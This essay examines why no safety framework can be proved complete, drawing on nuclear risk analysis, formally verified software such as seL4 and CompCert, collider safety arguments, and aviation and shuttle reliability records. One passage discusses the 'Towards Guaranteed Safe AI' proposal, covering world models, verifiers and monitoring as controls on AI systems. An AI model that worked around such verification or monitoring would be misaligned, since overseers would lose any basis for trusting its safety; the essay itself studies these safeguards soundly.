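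The real evidence is even weaker, because an accident that happens gets its own line in the table, so the "other" line never has any accidents recorded against it. Kaplan and Garrick point this out themselves, but they still treat the empty record as evidence like any other. It cannot show how rare surprises are, because it would stay empty however often they happened. Counting the accidents that have had to move from "other" to a line of their own would be more informative.

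The table also needs a figure for damage, but the method gives only a frequency. The "other" category includes both a jammed door and a melted core. An analyst could enter the worst harm the plant could do, but would then be treating every surprise as a catastrophe.

Wortman and Kee go further and argue that undiscovered ways for a safety system to fail have no computable probability. Any failure that matters will presumably show up eventually, they say, but nobody can tell when the last one has been found. They disagree with Kaplan and Garrick partly about what a probability is. Kaplan and Garrick treat it as a degree of belief, so anyone can state one for "other". But two careful people can state very different probabilities, and neither can show that the other person is wrong.

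Wortman and Kee also claim that leaving out unknown failures always makes the final estimate too optimistic. That is true if everything else in the estimate is right. But analysts can exaggerate the dangers they list, and EPRI thought the Reactor Safety Study had probably done so.

Salmon's solution is to avoid the catch-all. He considers it futile to look for an objective answer to how probable the evidence would be if the truth were something nobody had thought of. He therefore compares only the theories that people have stated:

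P(T₁ given E) / P(T₂ given E) = [P(T₁) × P(E given T₁)] / [P(T₂) × P(E given T₂)]

Here T₁ and T₂ are two theories and E is the evidence. The formula leaves out the catch-all, so we can use it to judge which theory is doing better, but not whether either is likely to be true.

That may be enough for a physicist choosing what to work on, but not for a regulator who has to decide whether a reactor's risk of core damage is below a fixed limit. Kaplan and Garrick make the same kind of comparison when they defend reactors by arguing that any alternative has the same gap in its analysis. Their defence works only if the gaps are about the same size, but a new type of machine probably has more undiscovered ways to fail than one that people have run for a century.

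In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences* (Garrick, 2018), Garrick still calls incompleteness the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out above all others. He attributes much of it to choice, saying that analysts know how to do more complete assessments but don't do them because the regulations don't require it. His examples are things people can name, such as several reactors failing together or roads that emergency crews can't use. He may well be right that most of the practical improvement would come from including such items, but the "other" line would still have no number.

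### Gödel and closed systems

The argument doesn't depend on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a machine could list, contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. A system is complete in his sense if it can prove or disprove every statement in its own language. This kind of completeness has almost nothing to do with whether a list of dangers leaves anything out. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete in Gödel's sense, but a risk analysis that used only addition could still omit a danger such as the rattlesnake in the mailbox.

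Another difference between the two results is that Gödel showed such formal systems are incomplete, whereas a risk framework may well be complete even though its owner can't prove it.

The argument also does not depend on undecidability in computing, the result that no single program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. The two backup pumps have only four combinations of working and failed, which anyone can check by hand. The list of combinations does not include the shared cause that makes both pumps fail together, and using a faster computer would not add it.

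As the example of the pumps suggests, some claims of completeness can be proved, because people can go through every case in a small system. This narrows the claim that no framework can be proved complete. Suppose a safety interlock has eight switches, each either on or off. An engineer can check that none of the 256 settings opens both doors of an airlock at once. Oreskes and colleagues accept that the purely mathematical parts of a model can be verified in this way.

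The engineer has proved only that the *description* of the interlock is safe. The real switches might stick halfway, or water might connect two wires. The engineer can add these possibilities to the description and check all the cases again, but cannot prove in the same way that the new description covers everything that could happen to the device. Software proofs have the same limit, though they can cover far more cases than anyone could check by hand. So completeness can be proved relative to a stated description, but not for a framework that makes a promise about the world.

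### Isn't all knowledge fallible?

A sceptic might say that nothing else can be proved either. People don't worry about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, even though nobody can prove that it will. If completeness is uncertain only in that sense, regulators can safely ignore the problem.

Stanford replies that some doubts are indeed idle, such as the thought that a powerful demon might be deceiving us about everything. Such a doubt applies equally to every belief, so it gives no special reason to distrust any of them. His own doubt rests on scientists' track record of failing to think of serious alternatives. Risk analysts have missed important possibilities too. Lewis and colleagues found that the reactor study had searched for shared causes in too few places, and Boeing's engineers did not foresee how small cracks could join up in a fuselage. These cases can't show how often such failures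 happen, but they give some practical reason to doubt that a risk analysis is complete.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher responds more bluntly to doubts of this kind by asking for an actual rival explanation before worrying about it. Engineers do much the same when they ask a critic to name the danger they have missed. This is a reasonable rule for deciding which particular defences to fund, since nobody can design one against an unnamed danger. But it is a weaker reason to trust a list of reactor dangers than to trust a theory of light, because the first sign of a missing danger may be an accident, whereas a physicist who waits for a better theory loses some time.

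The sceptic is right that we can have reason to believe a framework is complete even if nobody can prove it. The encyclopedia article *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis* separates the claim that evidence can't prove a theory from the stronger claim that evidence can't even make it probable. The argument about completeness needs only the weaker claim. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, thinks the general case for underdetermination rests on a poor account of how evidence supports theories. Even if he is right, a long and varied search that finds nothing new would be good evidence that a framework is complete, but it wouldn't prove it.

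### Does a framework need to be complete?

Wendy Parker, a philosopher who works on climate models, would question the goal of proving a framework complete. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), she points out that scientists usually know from the outset that their models are false in some respects, because they simplify on purpose. She thinks people should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes a case in which climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but not when estimating certain other things.

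Parker defines a model as adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. A type of use covers who uses the model, how, and in what circumstances. In her example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use a model to predict whether the sea will rise to dangerous levels at certain places on the coast within 48 hours. The model has to work in the usual circumstances, which she describes as no power cuts to the computers, a climate like today's, "etc."

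This answers the demand that a framework describe everything, but it is a weaker objection to a definition of completeness that already counts only omissions that would change the decision. Calling a framework adequate for preventing meltdowns means, among other things, that nothing missing from it is likely to cause one. Parker's "etc." therefore still includes the unlisted assumptions.

The purpose can also contain a hidden assumption. Some analysts working on the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada said that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. A tool that is adequate for one purpose may also end up serving another, as happened when alignment software that was adequate for Ariane 4 was reused on Ariane 5.

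Parker's approach works best where people get frequent results. Storm forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and after enough storms they can say with some confidence how reliable their model is, at least while the climate stays much the same. They don't need a proof, because adequacy requires only that success be very likely. Nuclear regulators are in a much worse position, because meltdowns are too rare and too harmful for them to test their framework this way.

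## What does a mathematical proof of safety leave unproved?

Nuclear regulators have to rely on tests and past experience, but software engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program behaves as required in every case. This is called formal verification, and a computer usually checks each step of the proof. That makes formal verification the hardest test of the claim that nobody can prove a safety framework complete.

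### What goes in and what comes out

The engineers start with a program, a specification of what it should do, and a model of the machine that will run it. They end with a theorem that links the three:

For every run r: if the program can produce r on the modelled machine, then r meets the specification.

Suppose a program averages two whole numbers, a and b, where a is no larger than b, by adding them, dividing by two and rounding down. The specification requires a result between a and b. If the machine model is ordinary arithmetic, the proof is short. The sum a + b is at least 2a and at most 2b, so half of it lies between a and b. Rounding down can't take the result below a, because a is a whole number.

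The program can give the wrong answer on a small computer that stores numbers only up to 32,767, the limit that the Ariane 5 software exceeded. The average of 20,000 and 30,000 should be 25,000, but their sum is too large to store. On many processors it wraps round to −15,536, so the program returns −7,768. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies to a machine that can store any number, which this computer can't.

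The specification also has a gap, since a program that ignored b and always returned a would meet it. An engineer who notices these problems can tighten the specification and add the limit to the machine model. The proof then fails, which exposes the bug, but somebody has to think of the limit first. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, a page by a team of verification researchers, warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

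### The seL4 kernel

That team verified seL4, an operating system kernel (the core that manages memory and keeps other programs apart). In 2009 the developers finished proving that seL4's code does what its specification describes and nothing more. They have since proved security properties too, such as integrity, which means that one program can't alter another's data without permission. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, announced a proof of confidentiality on 64-bit ARM processors, which means that a program can't learn information without permission.

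The developers also publish their assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. They assume that about 340 lines of low-level ARM code are correct, that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper state, and that no device bypasses the processor to overwrite the kernel's memory. For confidentiality, they also assume that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak, which they know is false. For example, a program may learn something about another by timing its own operations. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only leaks through the channels in the model.

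For one part of the proof, the developers had to work out which conditions would make memory behave normally while the kernel runs. They proved that the kernel meets the conditions they listed, but the proof checker did not check whether they had listed every condition that matters. They write that "you have to trust us" on this. The Reactor Safety Study had the same problem with its list of accidents, on a much larger scale.

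The developers describe their list of assumptions as exhaustive. This is plausible only because one of them, that the hardware works correctly, rules out everything that could go wrong with a chip, from overheating to a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory.

The seL4 project reports no functional defects in its kernel's 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers. These functional defects are departures from the specification, so a kernel that correctly implemented a bad specification would have none. The developers still run tests, partly to check that the specification describes what they wanted.

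### Looking for bugs in verified software

Outsiders have also searched verified systems for bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In such systems, several computers hold copies of the same data and have to keep them consistent even if a machine crashes or the network loses a message. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and subjecting the systems to network faults and disk errors, and found 16 bugs.

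| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Developers expected each request to arrive in one piece, and the server crashed when one didn't |
| Tools for checking the proofs | 3 | When the proof checker crashed, another tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | The server was allowed to carry out the same request twice |

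The researchers demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program to disable its filter for repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider it a bug.

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules that keep the computers consistent with each other. Over one year, users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs across four unverified systems. Those systems are much larger and have far more users, so the totals aren't comparable, but the proofs do seem to have worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

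One crash did happen in code that a tool had generated from verified code. If one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of a type of memory while listing the requests that server had missed. The proof did not cover memory use, much as the averaging proof did not cover the size of numbers.

Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the bugs lay at the boundary between verified and unverified parts, not deeper in the unverified parts. That conclusion partly reflects where they looked, because their study excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the proof checkers. The contrast between the boundary and the protocols is stronger evidence, since they searched both.

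In an earlier study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor. One of them was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its translation preserves what the program does. They built a tool that writes random but valid programs, compiled each program with several compilers, and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

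In three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. By Fonseca and colleagues' count, 11 of them were in CompCert. But they found none in CompCert's middle stages, where every other compiler had some. By early 2011 the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could no longer find mistranslations, after about six years of processor time.

One of CompCert's faults, similar to the one in Ariane 5, was that it sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. The proof had not ruled this out because CompCert's model of the processor left out this limit. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so the fault did no harm.

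### Smith's argument

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) had already explained why gaps like these would remain. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, wrote the paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. One of his examples was a false alarm in 1960, when an American warning system reported the rising moon as a massive missile attack (Ladkin, 1996, *Limiting Program Verification*). Software proved to match its specification would have raised the same alarm if the people who wrote the specification had not thought of the moon.

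Smith argued that people need a model of the part of the world a program deals with before they can write the program. The model includes some features, such as the speed and direction of an object, and ignores the rest. A proof can show that the program is right according to the model. But the computer acts in the world, where the ignored features still exist. No proof can show that the model matches the world, because the world is not a mathematical object. Smith therefore thought it misleading to call a program "correct" when it only agrees with another description.

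The safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes, in a column quoted on a blog by egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. The Ariane 5 failure partly supports her claim, since the rocket's guidance unit shut down exactly as specified.

Smith's argument is sound, but it isn't a reason to prefer testing to proof, since testers also have to decide which features of the world to reproduce. It also doesn't show how wide the gap between model and world is in a given case. The gap is usually narrow for a processor, because the manufacturer builds the chip to fit a written description of its instructions. Engineers building a missile warning system have to do the reverse and fit their model to the sky.

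### What AI has changed

Until recently, proofs like seL4's took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs use). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

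Engineers had already been testing these libraries by bombarding them with semi-random inputs to see whether they crashed. Anthropic turned 239 of these tests into statements about every possible input. Claude wrote the proofs, and an established proof checker called Rocq confirmed them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the conditions. The test program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, provided that:

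- the input is smaller than 64 megabytes;
- the program runs as a single thread, with all its code in one file;
- it runs on a RISC-V processor that matches the model;
- Linux behaves as modelled and supplies a fixed amount of memory.

These are strong results, but a library that silently returned a wrong answer could still satisfy the theorem if the test did not check for it. The conditions also differ from ordinary use. Leip (2026) reports in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that Anthropic notes most people run these libraries on other types of processor and with different supporting code. The proofs do not automatically carry over, because they concern the compiled instructions, which differ between types of processor.

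A week later, Leip's team published a proof for a program running on x86, a common type of processor. This proof also assumes, among other things, that the processor matches one specific model and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

In November, Google DeepMind went further and proved properties that users care about directly. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that proved key security properties, such as authentication, of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checked. The result still depends on the correctness of about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and define "secure". People have far less to review, about one line for every 250 lines of proof, but those 26,000 lines could still contain a mistake.

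Mistakes outside the proof can reach users. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the developers, reported in February that a bug in an internal component had made a formally verified cryptographic library produce wrong results. The critic pointed out that it made no difference to the people affected whether the fault lay in the verified part or in the component beneath it.

AI has made proofs much easier to write, so more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say that specifications and models are now the bottleneck. AI can help write those too, but a proof checker can't verify that they describe what people want or how the world behaves.

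### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying the same approach to AI systems themselves, by equipping them with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification *relative to the world model*. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of serious harm.

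Smith's objection applies directly, because the proof assumes that the world model is right, which nobody can prove. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the model, but answer that the model need not be exact. It can be cautious, allowing for more outcomes than will occur, and it can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. Developers could also limit a system to a narrow task that is easier to model, and watch for signs that the model has failed.

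Making a model more cautious helps only up to a point. Suppose an AI system controls the cooling of the imaginary nuclear plant, and the core stays covered if at least 100 litres of water a second reach it. A modeller might expect the pumps to supply between 150 and 200 litres, but allow for as little as 120 in case weed gets into the intake. The verifier may still find a proof. If the modeller also allows for a completely blocked intake, the flow can fall to zero, and no controller could keep the core covered. To get a guarantee, the modeller has to exclude the blocked intake or give it a small probability. Either choice is an assumption about weed that the verifier can't check.

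Monitoring would catch weed that builds up slowly, because the measured flow would drift from the model's prediction. The operators could then switch to a simpler backup. But this works only if the mismatch appears before the damage, and if the backup is safe in a situation that nobody modelled.

The proposal's greatest advantage may be that it calls for developers to write down the world model. Critics could then look for what the model omits, though they might not find everything. That search is difficult when a company's confidence rests on tests whose assumptions nobody has listed.

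The proofs of 2026 weaken a different objection to the proposal, that proofs about useful systems would take too much work. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can write a good enough world model. The programs in those proofs run on processors with published instruction sets, whereas a world model for an AI system that advises doctors would have to predict what the doctors do with the advice.

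## How much danger can lie outside the model?

Nobody can prove that a risk analysis leaves nothing out, but regulators need to know whether the omitted danger is a trivial part of the total or most of it. They can sometimes learn something about how large the omitted danger is without knowing what it is.

### A one-in-a-billion report

Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this figure assumes the report's argument is sound. An argument can account for errors in some of its parts, but it can't fully account for the chance that the argument as a whole is wrong, since that would take a further argument.

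Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with the argument sound or with it flawed, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. The sum therefore becomes

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

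The report supplies only P(X given A). In their example, Ord and colleagues give a very solid-looking argument a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. They also suppose that even with a flawed argument, the catastrophe would have only one chance in 1,000 of happening. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the possible flaw. If the analysts worked for another year and cut their own estimate to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change, unless the extra work also made a flaw less likely.

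Doubts this small matter only when the reported probability is tiny. They would make no practical difference to a reported 10% chance of catastrophe.

The chance that the report contains a serious error may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct rather than error, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Physics may also have a different error rate than biomedicine.

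### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Astronomers who want to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth might use Newton's laws as their theory. Their model would contain the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies they chose to include, and they might leave out some of the planets. They would then calculate the asteroid's path. The argument is sound if the theory and the model are accurate enough for the purpose and the calculation is correct:

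P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given theory) × P(calculation correct)

If these probabilities are 99.9%, 99% and 99.5%, the argument has about a 1.6% chance of being flawed.

The usual division of uncertainty into parameter and model uncertainty leaves out mistakes in calculation, which seem to be common. Studies suggest that hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on the right dose. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another team's software expected metric. A bug in a standard Java search routine went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists.

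A theory can be wrong even if every calculation is correct. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat to estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. It is actually about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. The paper's main example of a failed model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test, but its explanation, which involves lithium, is doubtful.

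### The collider safety reports

Ord and colleagues applied their method to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, some people feared it might create a strangelet. This hypothetical clump of matter could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth.

Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time. Dar and colleagues argued in 1999 that if such collisions produced dangerous strangelets, some would end up in stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more stellar explosions than they do. From this they calculated that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

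The argument has about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.9999³⁰, or about 99.7%, which leaves roughly a 0.3% chance of a flaw.

This is only the chance that the argument is flawed. To compare it with the physicists' figure, we also need the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. If that chance is more than about one in 1.5 million, the possible flaw adds more risk than the argument's own upper limit.

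In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that such collisions are safe, because if they usually destroyed planets, only people on the lucky planets that survived could look at the evidence. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw in the argument had not hidden a higher risk.

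The physicists also misread their own figures. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stresses that they had calculated upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Dar and colleagues' limit for the planned ten-year run was two in 100 million, and they added that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million such runs. If each run carried the maximum risk their limit allowed, the collider would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

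A second group wrote that limits as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised such remarks, the group withdrew them and said that it relied mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets don't exist. Those reasons may well be good enough, but Kent understood that the US government had approved the collider partly on the basis of the original version of the group's paper, and knew of no attempt to seek approval again. The mistake lay in how people interpreted the result, so checking the theory, model or calculations would not have caught it.

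### Are the two extra numbers just guesses?

The formula needs the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe if there is one, and nobody can measure either. The result depends heavily on the second number. With a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the report's one-in-a-billion risk rises to about one in 100,000 if a flawed argument leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, but only to about two in a billion if it leaves a one-in-a-million chance.

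Ord and colleagues admit that the numbers are guesses, but reply that taking the report at face value is also a guess, because it assumes the chance of a flaw is zero. They suggest working out what people would have to believe for the risk to be acceptable. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, they imagine a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must then be below about one in 6.5 million. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think nobody has justified a figure that low.

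It is more useful to disagree about how likely the disaster seemed before we heard the safety argument, because finding a flaw in the argument mostly returns us to that estimate. A physicist might say that 0.15% is far too high for a disaster that requires several improbable conditions to hold at once. Kent lists five such conditions for strangelets and reports that physicists generally find the arguments against three of them convincing. The physicist would still have to defend the lower estimate separately, because the original safety argument can't support it.

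Another objection is that the method would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and with billions of lives at stake even a minute chance looks unacceptable. Ord and colleagues answer that since nobody knows of a way for a pencil to do this, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works for pencils, but it requires somebody to judge which proposed dangers are plausible enough to count, a judgement the formula doesn't provide.

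They also apply the method to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and we should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million still brings the average to about one in ten million, 100 times the report's figure.

Some chance of error always remains, but independent arguments can make it smaller. In 2008, Giddings and Mangano addressed fears that the Large Hadron Collider would create dangerous tiny black holes with a series of arguments, each covering cases in which the one before it fails. They argued that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If the black holes didn't evaporate, they would probably stay electrically charged, and then cosmic rays would already have exposed the Earth to the same danger. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer than the Earth's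 natural lifetime to consume it or also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the original example, this cuts the total risk from one in a million to about two in a billion. But arguments can share a weakness, just as the backup pumps did. If 5% of flaws affect both arguments, perhaps because both rely on the same theory, the total risk is about 52 in a billion. The second argument still reduces the risk a great deal, but far less than it would if all flaws were independent.

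### What a clean record can show

People who distrust long arguments may prefer to run the system and count the failures. Suppose it runs n times without failing, and each run has the same probability p of failure, independently of the others. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians often look for the value that would produce a record this clean only 5% of the time:

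(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has run n times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 rocket launches without a failure, for example, the bound is about 1%. The rocket may be much safer than that, but its launch record alone isn't enough to show it.

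Civil aviation rules call for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation from certain causes. To demonstrate this by the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would take 340 years. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives a similar calculation for a system ten times more reliable. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure.

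The requirement isn't absurdly strict. In a fleet of 1,000 airliners, one failure per billion hours means roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They asked how anyone could know that software had met such a target. Suppose that we have no prior opinion about a program's failure rate, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing. They show that the chance of it running for another t hours without failing is

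t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 50% chance of 1,000 more and a 9% chance of 10,000 more. An even chance of a billion clean hours requires a billion clean hours of testing first. The rule of three requires more testing because 95% confidence is a higher standard than even odds.

Engineers usually have some prior opinion of their software, perhaps because the same team has built good software before. Littlewood and Strigini agree that this should count, but they show how strong that opinion would have to be. If engineers test for only 1,000 hours and want to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure, they must have been almost convinced before the test began. A good track record doesn't justify that much confidence. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the standard estimate of its chance of success next time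 is 11/12. And in practice nobody could be sure that the first ten products had met such a strict target.

Building the system from several separately written programs doesn't avoid the impossibly long tests, because engineers would need them to establish by experiment that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that each fail once in a million runs and vote on every output. If the failures are independent and the system runs once a second, the chance that two versions fail together during an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about 1%. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments, using several versions helped much less than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle.

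Computers can now simulate huge numbers of tests. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini say that this has helped, but that it shifts the doubt to whether the simulated tests are realistic and whether the software that marks them is right. More tests of the same kind won't check those assumptions. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since it depends on the system and the evidence.

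They had suggested in 1993 designing plants and aircraft that don't have to rely on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines at the time told analysts never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Twenty years later, the requirements had become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for an earlier one.

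### Counting the kinds that appear once

A record with incidents in it can be more informative than a clean one. Suppose an airline has logged 200 incidents and sorted them by cause, and 12 of them have a cause that no other incident shares. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next incident will have a new cause is 12/200, or 6%.

If we shuffle the 200 incidents, the last one will be new to somebody who has seen the other 199 only if none of those is of the same kind. That is true of 12 of the 200 incidents, so the next incident should have about a 12 in 200 chance of being new. This estimate uses surprises that have actually happened, unlike the empty "other" line in a table of scenarios.

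It assumes that incidents keep coming independently from an unchanging source. New aircraft or a successful repair would break that assumption. Suppose one fault caused half of the 200 incidents and the airline has now eliminated it. Future incidents should be half as frequent, but the share of them that are new should rise from 6% to about 12%.

The estimate also depends on how people sort the incidents. If they treat every bird strike as a separate kind because the birds differ, far more kinds will have only one example. The estimate also doesn't measure severity. A new kind of incident might be minor, like a broken coffee machine, or catastrophic, like a wing falling off, and the worst kinds may be so rare that they contribute almost nothing to the 6%.

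### The Boeing 787 batteries

Comparing analysts' predictions with what happened is a direct way to measure what they miss. In January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its battery overheated. Boeing had predicted that a battery cell would vent (release hot gas or fluid) about once in ten million flight hours. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours by the time of these incidents.

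At the predicted rate, the fleet should have had about 0.005 such events by then. The chance of two or more would have been about one in 70,000, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) records a third event in January 2014, making three in less than 250,000 hours, which is at least 120 times the predicted rate.

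Boeing's analysis identified overcharging as the only known way for a 787 battery to catch fire, so the company designed strong protections against it. Boeing assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would make only that cell vent, without a fire. AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014) reports that Boeing gave no engineering justification for this assumption. In both 787 battery incidents, the failure spread from one cell to the others.

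During development, engineers tested the battery by driving a nail into a cell to cause a short circuit, and the rest of the battery survived. But they had left out the wire that grounds the battery in the aircraft. When investigators repeated the test with the wire connected, the whole battery overheated. The Japan Transport Safety Board also thinks Boeing's predicted rate was probably unsound, because it came from the failure records of similar batteries. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the model was inadequate, so more careful arithmetic would not have helped.

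### The space shuttle and NASA's allowance

The space shuttle's risk estimates changed greatly over the years:

| Date and type of analysis | Estimated chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|
| 1982, engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983, with more use of data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995, partial risk assessment | 1 in 131 |
| 1998, similar to 1995 | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010, full risk assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

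NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two crews, those of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of about one in 68 missions. The full risk assessments give estimates close to this rate, but when analysts made them, they already knew about at least one of the main causes of each accident.

NASA later used its final model to estimate the actual risk at each launch, and got about one in 12 for the first flight. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, then removed what analysts had learned from the two accidents. They estimate that just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis could have found at the time. These hindsight figures also come from a model, so they are less reliable than a count of accidents.

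Engineers already knew that cold could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, as happened to Challenger, and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, as happened to Columbia. They underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had gone well. The risk also changed during the programme. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with an environmental or workplace rule, more debris hit the orbiter and the estimated risk rose by about 80%.

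Other industries show similar gaps, but the evidence varies in strength. Benjamin and colleagues count three nuclear accidents with melted cores in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study had predicted one per 20,000. Even if that prediction were right, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more such accidents, so this is much weaker evidence than the batteries provide. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the study examined American reactors and one of the three accidents was at Chernobyl.

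The data on rockets are better because they include whole families of rockets, not only the famous failures. Of the first five launches in each of 15 families, 28% failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. Benjamin and colleagues found that, for the systems they studied closely, the risk of loss halved after roughly 40 flights, as engineers discovered the causes of failure, partly by losing rockets, and removed them.

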